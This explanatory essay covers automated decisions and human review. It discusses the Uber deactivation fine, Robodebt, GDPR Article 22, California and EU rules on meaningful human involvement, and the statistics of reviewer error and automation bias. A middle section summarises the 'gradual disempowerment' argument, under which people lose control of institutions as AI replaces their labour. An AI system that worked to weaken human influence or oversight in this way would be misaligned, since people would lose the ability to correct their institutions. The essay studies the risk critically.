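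In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for conduct between 2018 and 2022, in a case that is still in dispute. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, software temporarily deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and drivers could earn nothing through Uber in the meantime. Persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority found that these deactivations broke the GDPR's ban on fully automated decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them.

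The investigation began when 171 French drivers complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. France's data protection authority, CNIL, received the complaint, but the Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in both the fraud and the ratings decisions.

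Uber denied ever having automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. A suspension could follow if, for example, its systems concluded that a driver had taken a detour to raise the fare. Uber also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, and said it had deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021.

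That figure covers one year and one reason for deactivation. It leaves out temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, which may have affected far more people. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) notes that the authority has not published its own total. There is also no published figure for how many suspended drivers had cheated. If, for example, 1,000 drivers lost a day's income and 900 of them had done nothing wrong, each would be harmed less than by a permanent deactivation, but the software would still be very inaccurate.

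An earlier case suggests why Uber and a regulator might disagree about whether a human took part. In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków had investigated every case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court found Uber had not shown this work to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and Uber gave no examples of a conversation with a driver that had led to a decision about whether to make a temporary block permanent. According to Fountain Court Chambers, the lower court had accepted the human reviews as real, but the appeal court overturned that finding.

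According to Eurofound, the court also ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions. A driver accused of "fraud" without details can't show that roadworks forced him to take a longer route. In this case the failures of explanation and review made each other worse, because a reviewer who never hears from the driver doesn't learn about the roadworks either.

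Uber has appealed against the 2026 fine, and the outcome is uncertain. In early October the European Data Protection Board recorded that there was no final judicial decision, and Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), dated 4 November, mentions the appeal but no ruling. According to a May 2026 analysis cited by PPC Land, courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in fines announced under the GDPR. Uber is also contesting the authority's fines from 2023 and 2024.

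Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026) reports that Uber told journalists it had stopped the temporary fraud suspensions in 2021 and deactivations based on ratings in 2022. The company now offers human review and a way to dispute a suspension. Drivers who lost income in 2018 waited eight years for the decision to fine Uber, and the money from an administrative fine doesn't go to them. A Swiss digital rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation.

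### What people controlled before automation

These systems should be compared with officials as they actually work, not with an ideal official who listens patiently to everyone and decides correctly. Michael Lipsky's classic 1980 study *Street-Level Bureaucracy* describes teachers, police officers and welfare workers with too many cases and too little time, who ration their attention and develop routines to get through the day. An applicant might never find out what such an official thought of her, let alone challenge it. An official's reasoning can be as opaque as a computer model's, and he may not remember it a month later.

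Human decisions also vary a great deal. In *Refugee Roulette*, a 2007 study of the American asylum system, Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag compared judges in the same court. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another to 88%. Courts generally assigned cases without regard to their merits, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain such a gap, and for some Colombians, which judge they were assigned probably mattered more than their testimony.

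Welfare decisions show a similar but less extreme pattern. In 2013, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand studied applications for American disability insurance, using the fact that some examiners are stricter than others. They estimated that for about 23% of applicants, the result could depend on which examiner they got. These applicants had little control, because they couldn't choose their examiner and usually wouldn't have known which one to choose.

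Software could improve on this. If it applies the same rule to everyone, two people with identical records get the same result, and an auditor can run thousands of test cases through it, far more than a caseworker would agree to do. A strong argument for automation is that an office can fix a bad rule for everyone at once, whereas retraining fifty officials is slow and may not work.

But consistency also spreads mistakes. Suppose three of the city's ten caseworkers misread a certain kind of tax record. Thirty per cent of applicants with such a record are wrongly refused, and the other caseworkers may notice that their colleagues' decisions look odd. If software misreads the record, every one of those applicants is refused, and no differing decision in the office reveals the problem. Applicants who try again are judged by the same rule.

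Under the older Australian procedure, compliance officers had legal powers to get pay details from employers, which a former employee often couldn't do, particularly if she had left on bad terms. Relying on officers also limited the number of people the department could pursue. At 20,000 files a year, the 866,857 discrepancies would have taken about 43 years. Nobody had designed this limit as a safeguard, but it protected many people from wrong demands. It presumably also left some real overpayments uncollected.

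None of this establishes how accurate officials were under the old procedure. They started with the files most likely to contain an overpayment, so their error rate, even if low, would not be directly comparable with Robodebt's. For a proper comparison, the department would have had to test both procedures on the same random sample of files and check the results against payslips. It could have learned something similar from its 2015 pilot and manual programme, but it launched the online system nationally without properly evaluating either.

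### Software, policy and the burden of proof

The manual programme nevertheless helps separate the causes of harm. In 2015, staff handled cases that the online system would later process, but they worked from the same employer data and raised a debt if the person didn't respond. The most damaging rule therefore applied even when a human handled the case. A caseworker who must average the income of everyone who fails to reply will be slower than a computer but produce the same wrong debt.

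The software added errors of its own. According to the Commission, the online system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and counted earnings twice when it failed to match two versions of an employer's name. The platform occasionally went down, and the department had not tested its screens with users. Better engineering could have prevented these faults, but averaging would still have been unlawful.

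Political targets explain much of the remaining loss of control. The government expected the wider package of measures to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt, and those savings depended on using few staff. Officials therefore had a reason to leave out the telephone number and to avoid asking whether the scheme needed new legislation. The department eventually had to bring in many temporary workers to handle enquiries, so the scheme didn't achieve the low staffing its budget relied on.

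In the other cases, automation was responsible for different shares of the harm. If Dutch officials had selected families at random, the discrimination in the model would have disappeared, but the selected families would still have had to repay a year's allowance over a small shortfall. In Michigan, a human investigator with enough time would probably have prevented many findings of fraud by asking claimants what had happened, so automation caused more of the harm there, along with the rule that treated silence as guilt. Uber's drivers would still have depended on customers' ratings if a manager had made each decision, though a manager could have noticed that a passenger had a grudge.

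The software contributed to the harm as well as the policy. The Australian government is unlikely to have planned 866,857 reviews if each had needed an officer's full attention. Automation made it easy to shift the burden of proof onto recipients, because sending another letter cost the department almost nothing, while answering it could take the recipient days of work. Shifting that work back to the department, for instance by requiring evidence before any demand for money, would have protected people even with the same software.

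### Gradual disempowerment

In the 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues raise a more far-reaching fear, that people could lose control over their institutions without any scandal on the scale of Robodebt. They argue that governments, companies and other institutions serve people's interests partly because people control them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need people. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and companies need workers and customers, which gives these groups some influence even where they have few formal rights.

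If AI becomes able to do more of this work at lower cost, a company that keeps using people may lose business to one that doesn't, and governments may fear falling behind other states. Each replacement can look sensible, and this can happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone. But as institutions come to depend less on people, they face fewer consequences for ignoring them. A government that gets its revenue from automated industries and uses software for its administration has less to fear from a strike or from officials who refuse an unlawful order.

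Kulveit and colleagues also argue that losses of control in one area can speed up losses in others. For example, people who earn less can spend less on campaigns for better laws, and weaker laws may let companies replace them faster. At some point people could lose the means to reverse the process. Kulveit and colleagues regard this as a possible catastrophe for humanity, which is a much larger claim than that a benefit office may stop listening to its applicants.

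One reply is that formal control doesn't disappear when people stop working. Citizens would still have votes and courts, and they could tax the owners of AI and share the proceeds. Robodebt partly supports this, because two recipients with lawyers eventually helped to end a scheme that ministers had defended for years. It also shows how long an institution can resist, even when a tribunal has repeatedly told it that its evidence is inadequate. It is harder to say whether rights alone would be enough if officials, judges and voters had all lost much of their practical importance.

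States also already support many people whose labour they don't need, such as pensioners and people with severe disabilities, but this support may not carry over to a society that needs almost nobody's work. Pensioners vote in large numbers, and support for pensions still comes partly from workers the economy does need, most of whom have older relatives and expect to grow old themselves.

People could also use AI to gain influence. An assistant that explained a debt notice and drafted an objection might have helped thousands of Australians who couldn't understand how the department had calculated their debt. But the department could use AI too, to answer objections without considering them. Whether people gained influence would then depend on who had better systems and whether someone had to take the objections seriously.

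States that live largely on oil revenue offer a rough test of the mechanism, because they depend less on taxing their citizens. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth was associated with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in a 2011 study and did not find that reliance on resources generally made them more authoritarian. Researchers still disagree after many decades of data on oil, so confident predictions about AI seem premature, although an economy that needed hardly any human labour would go well beyond anything in those data.

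The four cases can't settle the matter either. Australia's government relied no more on the labour of benefit recipients before Robodebt than after it, so a fall in its need for them can't explain why it began treating them worse. The scheme did reduce the role of compliance officers, through whom the department had learned about individual circumstances, and that fits one part of the argument. Uber needed drivers throughout but could do without any particular one, which suggests that an institution's dependence on a group may give its individual members little protection.

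A better test would follow many offices that automate at different times and to different degrees. Researchers could measure how long each office takes to change a rule after losing appeals about it, and whether the delay grows as the office cuts staff. They would need to include offices where nothing went visibly wrong, which rarely attract an inquiry. They would also need to follow the offices for long enough to tell a permanent loss of influence from the confusion that often follows a new computer system.

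## What the law counts as human involvement

EU law treats a decision differently once a human has taken a genuine part in it, so it mattered whether Uber's team in Kraków had really examined drivers' cases. Most laws on automated decisions make a similar distinction. They either impose extra duties on a deployer that lets software decide alone or forbid the practice. Lawmakers differ on how much a human has to do before a decision stops counting as automated.

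### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit has a legal effect. Turning down a loan or job application is usually significant enough, but choosing which shoe advertisement a customer sees usually isn't.

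The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. An organisation may let software decide alone if the person has explicitly consented, if the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, or if EU or national law authorises it. If the organisation relies on consent or a contract, it must at least let the person get a human to intervene, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The invented city would normally need such a law to let software refuse benefits without caseworkers, because applicants have no contract with the city and would find it hard to refuse consent when they need the money.

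The legal result therefore depends on whether a human gets involved before or after the decision. If an online lender lets software refuse applicants and then offers them a call with an employee, the refusal is an automated decision and the call is a safeguard. If the employee examines each application before the refusal goes out, Article 22 doesn't apply. The lender then doesn't need to qualify for an exception or let applicants contest the decision under that article. This gives lenders a reason to involve an employee before the decision, even if the employee does very little.

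The Irish regulator's page describes processing as automated when it happens "without human intervention". Read literally, that would let a lender avoid Article 22 by having an employee press a key. In joint guidelines, the EU's data protection authorities say that an organisation can't avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight has to be meaningful rather than token, and the person doing it needs the competence and authority to change the decision.

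In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 so that companies could rely on the contract exception even where a human could make the same decision. This would have made it much easier to call automation "necessary". A Council draft of early 2026 dropped the change. This section describes the existing wording.

### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 leaves open what happens when one organisation's software produces a score and another organisation's employee acts on it. The CJEU addressed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA about her score, and the agency explained only in general terms how it calculated scores. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

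If that argument had succeeded, she would have had little chance of finding out what had happened. The bank could have said that its employee made the decision, and it could not have explained the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The EU court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract, according to the order as reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so an organisation must comply even if nobody objects.

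The judges gave no figure for "strongly". If a bank refuses 97 of every 100 applicants with low scores without looking at anything else, it clearly relies strongly on the score. If its staff read payslips and bank statements and still refuse 97, the refusal rate alone doesn't show whether they relied on the score or reached the same view independently. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in the refusal before it, whether German law provided a valid exception, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for using it.

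The judgment concerned credit scores that one company passes to another, but its reasoning plausibly applies more widely. If a city bought risk scores from a supplier and had caseworkers refuse nearly everyone above a threshold, the caseworkers' signatures would be a weak reason to say that no automated decision had taken place.

The Dutch data protection authority's *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) addresses software that only chooses whom to examine, as the childcare benefits model did. According to a government reply to the Tweede Kamer (2025), the lower house of parliament, the advice is that the tax authority may select people automatically without a specific law if it uses the selection only to judge whether to make enquiries, and if any consequences follow only after meaningful human intervention. The data protection authority's further conditions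 include, according to its *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken*, examining and countering the risk of discrimination beforehand and checking periodically whether discrimination is happening anyway.

This would have ruled out stopping a family's allowance because of its score. It is less convincing for people harmed by the investigation itself. A parent who has to find years of invoices loses time and sleep before any official decides anything. The same authority acknowledges elsewhere that further investigation can significantly affect a person.

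### What makes intervention meaningful

The guidelines on token involvement are short. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (consultation draft, March 2025) turns them into questions that an organisation can ask about its own reviewers. The questions give a fairly clear picture of what the authority would look for, though no single answer determines whether the intervention is meaningful.

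One factor is whether the reviewer can consider facts that the software left out. An address field may be empty because the person's address is protected, and a payment may look suspiciously large because somebody misplaced a comma. The authority thinks a decision may still be solely automated if the reviewer must judge the case on the same data as the software and can't correct them. In the benefit example, the caseworker needs to be able to read the dismissal letter and give it more weight than the tax record, and may also need to telephone the applicant.

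The reviewer must also understand roughly how the software reaches its results, including which inputs matter most and how often it's wrong. The authority cites an Austrian administrative court, which ruled that an organisation must train and instruct its staff so that they don't adopt the results uncritically. If one person doesn't know enough about both the software and the subject of the decision, the authority suggests using a team.

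Screens and instructions can undermine even a reviewer with all this knowledge. A red risk score suggests guilt before he has opened the file, and a choice limited to "yes" or "no" may rule out a compromise that an official could once have offered. The authority also describes an insurer's intermediary who tells reviewers not to find in favour of policyholders too often. A reviewer following that instruction might spend an hour on every claim and still not honestly consider the policyholder's circumstances.

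Reviewers with the formal power to override the software must also be able to use that power in practice. In one of the authority's examples, a manager sees at once that a warning about poor performance concerns the wrong employee, but nobody has shown her how to change it in the system. In the Polish employment offices described earlier, a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The authority says reviewers shouldn't be punished for a mistaken override, but it still expects the organisation to check the quality of their work. This is difficult to balance because, as the authority recognises, monitoring can make reviewers more reluctant to disagree with the software.

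The authority issued its final guidance in July 2025. It still requires reviewers to consider relevant factors beyond the software's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. The guidance interprets the GDPR and doesn't add to it. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Samenvatting Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) records that several respondents asked about the guidance's legal status and others wanted more precise definitions. A court could decide that a reviewer who falls short on one or two points has still done enough.

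### California's three conditions

California has written its test into binding rules. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026), technology counts as automated decision-making if it replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, and it does the latter when a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. A human is involved only if the reviewer:

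- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
- reviews and analyses the output together with any other information relevant to the decision; and
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The reviewer has to meet all three conditions. A loan officer who understands the credit score and is allowed to approve anyone, but never opens the payslips, doesn't count as human involvement. Neither does one who reads everything but needs a manager's permission to depart from the score. The regulations set no minimum time per case and don't require the reviewer to disagree with the software at any set rate.

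The regulations took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions. From then on, they must tell people before using software to make significant decisions about them, explain its use on request and, with some exceptions, let people opt out. If someone opts out after the processing has begun, the business must stop it within 15 business days.

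A business that meets the three conditions is exempt from all these duties. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2024) was broader, covering software that substantially facilitates human decisions as well as software that replaces them. Under that draft, a loan applicant might have had a right to know about the score even if a loan officer had examined every file conscientiously. As finally worded, these rules give the applicant no such right in that case, however much the score influenced the officer.

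If a human takes part without meeting the three conditions, the regulations require the business to explain what that human does. A notice couldn't honestly give applicants the impression that "our team reviews every application" if the team only clicked through the results.

The opt-out also has large exceptions. A business needn't offer it for hiring decisions if it uses the software only to assess how well applicants would do the job, and if the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers decisions about allocating work and pay. A business can also replace the opt-out with an appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision and must consider what the person appealing has submitted. The general test for human involvement requires the reviewer to look at relevant information but doesn't require anyone to ask the applicant for it.

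These rules do not cover public bodies, because the regulations classify government entities as "nonbusinesses". If the invented city were in California, it could use the same software to refuse benefits, and the applicant would have to look to other laws for protection.

### Dismissals and blocked accounts

A separate Californian law, SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act of 2026, covers employees. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that from 1 July 2027 employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human must corroborate the decision. The employer must tell the employee about the system and the human check, and describe the data used if the employee asks.

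Whether corroboration demands more than review depends on the evidence used. According to the same report, the human can use either the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files and work product. If warehouse software marks an employee as slow because her scanner's battery keeps failing, a manager who checks only the scanner data will find that they support dismissing her. To discover the mistake, he would have to talk to her or count the parcels she had packed.

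The California Legislature's *SB 947*, an analysis of the bill before its final passage, describes a stricter process. A human reviewer would investigate independently and collect supporting information, which may include witness interviews. If the reviewer can't corroborate the automated system's output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it against the worker. Unlike the broader tests of human involvement, this rule would give the reviewer's finding a definite effect on the outcome.

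Enforcement is weaker. The National Law Review reports that employees can't sue under the act for lost wages or distress, but can seek civil penalties of $500 per violation on the state's behalf. For a large employer, the penalties may cost less than a proper investigation. The signed law also exempts gig workers, though the analysis had listed deactivation among the decisions covered.

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024, which member states must put into national law by 2 December 2026, requires a human being to take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of anyone who works through a platform. The rule therefore covers the temporary blocks that Uber described as brief. Platforms must also have enough people with the training and authority to oversee their systems and override them, and must protect those people from dismissal or discipline for doing that work.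 This protection addresses the fear that kept Polish advisers from correcting profiles. Like the GDPR, the directive leaves regulators and courts to decide when a human who confirms a block has really taken the decision.

### Laws that rely less on the line

A test based on human involvement always leaves some software that influences decisions outside the law. Colorado tried to avoid this in its AI act of 2024, which covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. A person turned down by a human who had relied heavily on a software-generated score could still have rights under the act, including an appeal with human review where technically feasible. In 2026 the legislature replaced the act with SB 26-189, whose coverage also depends on the technology's influence on the decision, so human approval alone doesn't exempt a deployer.

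The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the British version of Article 22, still distinguishes solely automated decisions from others but gives the distinction less legal effect. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The new *Article 22A*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires anyone judging this to consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour. The more a hiring decision relies on a profile, the harder it should be for an employer to claim that the recruiter made it.

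Organisations in the UK may now make most such decisions without relying on one of the three European exceptions, as long as they don't use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. Because these organisations may usually automate the decision, they have less reason to pretend that a human reviewed it. But applicants are no longer protected by a general ban, and a human might not look at their case unless they ask.

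The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems whether or not a human makes the final decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

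Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Effective oversight under these two articles depends on both the provider and the deployer meeting their duties. Caseworkers who have thirty seconds per case may not have time to use even a well-designed override button, and a conscientious office may have bought software that shows its caseworkers only a score.

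Neither article specifies how carefully a human must examine a particular case. Both require an organisation to make good oversight possible, which is easier for an inspector to check than whether a caseworker thought about a case. The software's influence also affects whether the act's high-risk rules apply, because some systems that do only preparatory work and don't materially influence decisions are exempt, unless they profile people.

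The EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI until 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, the GDPR remains the main protection for most people in the EU assessed by software in these areas.

### Explanation and challenge

Under the GDPR, people subject to automated decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU court explained what that means in February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check, and she wanted to know why.

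The court held that the company had to describe the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed account of every computational step would not be enough, because she couldn't be expected to understand it. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. For the benefit applicant, the city could explain in a letter that it had counted wages from her former employer and that she would have qualified without them.

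The Dutch authority's draft guidelines also cover this right. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, they distinguish a general explanation of the process from a specific explanation of one decision. Explanation is meant to let people check whether the data are correct and the processing is lawful, and then use their rights to human intervention and challenge. A general explanation would tell the woman that the city reads tax records, but she would need the specific one to discover that her record is out of date.

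Companies often answer such requests by citing trade secrets. In the EU, the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment requires them to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to know. California's regulations let a business leave trade secrets out, but it must still provide enough information for people to understand how the technology processed their data and what output it produced about them. The business makes the first judgement about what is secret, and the person asking can't see what it has removed.

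The GDPR right is less clear for decisions that don't count as automated. Article 86 of the AI Act helps when a human has made the decision on the basis of a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human genuinely reviewed the case. Article 86 doesn't give them a new way to get the decision changed, so they still need to appeal under some other law.

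Under the Platform Work Directive, platform workers will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that an automated system took or supported, and to request a review. The platform will have to give written reasons for blocking an account and reply to a review request within two weeks, which may still be a long wait for a courier who depends on each week's earnings.

### A list approved in seconds

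A recruiter opens a list of 300 applicants whom software proposes to reject. The list shows each applicant's name and score. She scrolls to the bottom and clicks "approve all" after 45 seconds, or 0.15 seconds per applicant. She knows how the scores work and has the authority to keep any applicant.

| Law | Does her approval count as human involvement? | What an applicant could ask for |
|---|---|---|
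| GDPR, Article 22 | No, it is a token gesture | An explanation; human intervention and a chance to contest if the company relies on contract or consent |
| UK law after the 2025 act | Almost certainly not | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a chance to contest |
| California's privacy regulations, from January 2027 | No, she didn't analyse the scores with other relevant information | An explanation, and an opt-out or human appeal unless the hiring exception applies |
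| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The duties apply either way | An explanation of the software's role |
| California's SB 947, from July 2027 | The act covers discipline and dismissal, not hiring | Nothing under this act |

Under the GDPR, the answer doesn't depend on an official minimum time. The Dutch authority says no single amount of time is ideal, because the time needed varies with the decision. It cites research on content moderators at a large social network who had only a few seconds for each post, and whose presence suggested human agency "when there is actually very little". In the recruiter's case, the company would struggle to argue that she had considered 300 people's circumstances in less than a minute.

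More time would help only if she used it to examine more than the scores. If she spent all day on the list but could see only the scores, she would still fail California's requirement to consider other relevant information. If the company let her read every application but told her never to save more than three people, she would lack the authority to act on what she found.

All these tests are hardest to apply to a recruiter who opens every application, spends several minutes on each and then approves all 300 of the software's rejections. Her login records would not show whether the software was right every time or she was looking for reasons to agree with it. The Dutch authority suggests starting by monitoring how often reviewers reject the output, and occasionally inserting deliberately wrong results to see whether they notice. If the company hid ten obviously qualified applicants among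 the 300 and she rejected them too, it could no longer cite the hours she had spent as proof that a human had decided.

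## Human review of individual cases

Human review can meet every legal test of human involvement and still result in more wrong decisions than the software would have made alone. Whether review helps depends on three rates. The error rate, e, is the share of the software's outputs that are wrong. The catch rate, h, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer overrides. The false override rate, f, is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overrides.

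If every case has a yes-or-no answer, overriding a wrong output produces a right decision, and overriding a correct output produces a wrong one. In N cases the software makes N × e errors, and the reviewer misses a share 1 − h of them. The software gets the other N × (1 − e) cases right, and the reviewer spoils a share f of those. The number of wrong decisions after review is therefore:

N[e(1 − h) + (1 − e)f]

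In an invented city, an automated system makes 10,000 recommendations, and 5% of them are wrong. Suppose the caseworker who reviews them catches 40% of the wrong recommendations and mistakenly overrides 3% of the correct ones. He corrects 200 of the 500 errors but adds 285 new ones by overriding 3% of the 9,500 correct recommendations. The city ends up with 585 wrong decisions, compared with 500 if nobody had reviewed the recommendations.

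Review reduces the number of errors only if h/f is greater than (1 − e)/e. With an error rate of 5%, that threshold is 19, so the caseworker must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a correct one. He is only about 13 times as likely, so his review increases the number of errors. The threshold would be 4 if the software got 20% of cases wrong, and 99 if it got 1% wrong. Improving the software can therefore cause review to add errors where it used to reduce them, even if the caseworker works exactly as he did before.

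### Discernment and caution

Engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the 1950s out of work on radar. It helps explain why a reviewer who catches fewer errors can do more good. In this theory, a reviewer feels some degree of suspicion about each case and overrides the output when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but some correct outputs look odd and some wrong ones look fine.

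His results then depend on his discernment, which is how well he can tell wrong outputs from correct ones, and his caution, which is how high he sets the threshold. In the standard version of the theory, suspicion follows one bell curve for correct outputs and another of the same width for wrong outputs. Discernment, written d′, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. It equals z(h) − z(f), where z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. For the caseworker, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.03) is −1.88, so d′ is about 1.63.

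If he becomes more cautious without becoming more discerning, both h and f fall. The table shows the results for the same 10,000 applications.

| Caseworker's threshold | Catch rate (h) | False override rate (f) | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong decisions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No review | – | – | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| Low | 40% | 3% | 300 | 285 | 585 |
| Higher | 24% | 1% | 379 | 95 | 474 |
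| Very high | 17% | 0.5% | 414 | 48 | 462 |

If the caseworker gets no better at telling wrong recommendations from correct ones, no threshold for overriding them brings the number of wrong decisions much below 462. At ten minutes per application, he would spend about 1,667 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, to reduce errors by 38. Better discernment would help far more than greater caution. If he caught 70% of the wrong recommendations and still overrode only 1% of the correct ones, 245 wrong decisions would remain.

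These totals weight all errors equally, but a month without income usually hurts an applicant more than a mistaken payment hurts the city. Suppose the software recommends 2,500 refusals and 7,500 grants, and 250 recommendations of each kind are wrong. A caseworker with the low threshold corrects 100 of the wrongful refusals, but also overrides 3% of the 7,250 correct grants, wrongly refusing about 218 people. Wrongful refusals rise from 250 to about 368, even though the city may have introduced review to prevent them.

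The city can account for the harm of each kind of mistake by multiplying (1 − e)/e by the harm of a false override divided by the harm of a missed error. Suppose it considers a wrongful refusal five times as bad as a wrongful grant. Reviewing a recommended refusal is then worthwhile if h/f is above 1.8, rather than the 9 required if both mistakes were equally bad. For a recommended grant, the required ratio rises from 29 to 145. The caseworker should therefore question recommended refusals readily but almost never override a recommended grant.

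### Automation bias and override rates

Automation bias, or uncritical acceptance of a system's outputs, produces two kinds of error. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) describe errors of omission, when people fail to act because the system raised no alarm, and errors of commission, when they act on a wrong output despite contradictory information. A caseworker who refuses the woman her benefit with her dismissal letter on his desk commits an error of commission. Earlier research they review suggests that complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias worse, while having to answer to other people for a decision reduces it.

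In an experiment on electronic prescribing, wrong advice from the software increased prescribing errors by 56.9%, according to *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024). People can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a system's outputs after seeing it make errors, even if it is still more accurate than they are. This is called algorithm aversion.

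Critics often cite low override rates as evidence of automation bias. Officials in Catalonia use the RisCanvi tool to assess whether prisoners are likely to reoffend. Agudo and colleagues cite research by Saura and Aragó in which officials agreed with the tool 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of the prisoners it classified as high risk went on to reoffend. In Poland, the Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, reported in 2015 that employment advisers had changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the profiles that software produced for job seekers.

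An override rate can't show by itself whether reviewers are doing their job. In the invented city, the caseworker with the low threshold overrides 4.9% of recommendations and leaves 585 wrong decisions, while one with the higher threshold overrides 2.2% and leaves 474. The 18% figure for RisCanvi doesn't show it either. A prisoner with an 18% chance of reoffending may still be a much higher risk than most, so officials weren't necessarily wrong to accept the label in cases where the person did not reoffend.

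A low override rate limits how many errors a reviewer can have corrected. Catalan officials departed from RisCanvi in 3.2% of cases, so they can't have corrected its errors in more than that. The Polish advisers can't have corrected errors in more than 1% of cases, and some of their managers had prohibited them from correcting any.

Officials may also have practical reasons for agreeing with the system. When a Catalan official changes a risk rating, a second person has to validate the change, so agreeing takes less work. Agudo and colleagues add that officials probably don't know how often high-risk prisoners reoffend, because the system doesn't show them this figure. Without it, they can't sensibly decide how much to doubt a rating.

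### Reviewers who know no more than the software

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) tested reviewers who had the same information as the system they were checking. They asked 292 people in Switzerland, many of them students, to predict how American school students had ranked in a national maths test. Each participant saw 20 student profiles, each with nine facts such as favourite subject and family background. Participants also received an estimate from either a statistical model or another person. The researchers chose the estimates so that both sources were equally accurate.

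In one experiment, 108 randomly assigned participants had estimates of students' percentile ranks submitted unchanged, while the other 184 could adjust them. Human review made the estimates slightly less accurate, with an average error of 18.0 percentiles when participants could adjust them and 17.4 when they could not (p = 0.04).

Participants adjusted 63% of the estimates, so they were not simply approving what they saw. But they adjusted 60% of the estimates that were badly wrong (off by at least 26 percentiles) and 64% of the rest. Choosing at random which estimates to adjust would have been slightly better. When participants did adjust a badly wrong estimate, they moved it by 9.6 percentiles, compared with 11.3 for the others.

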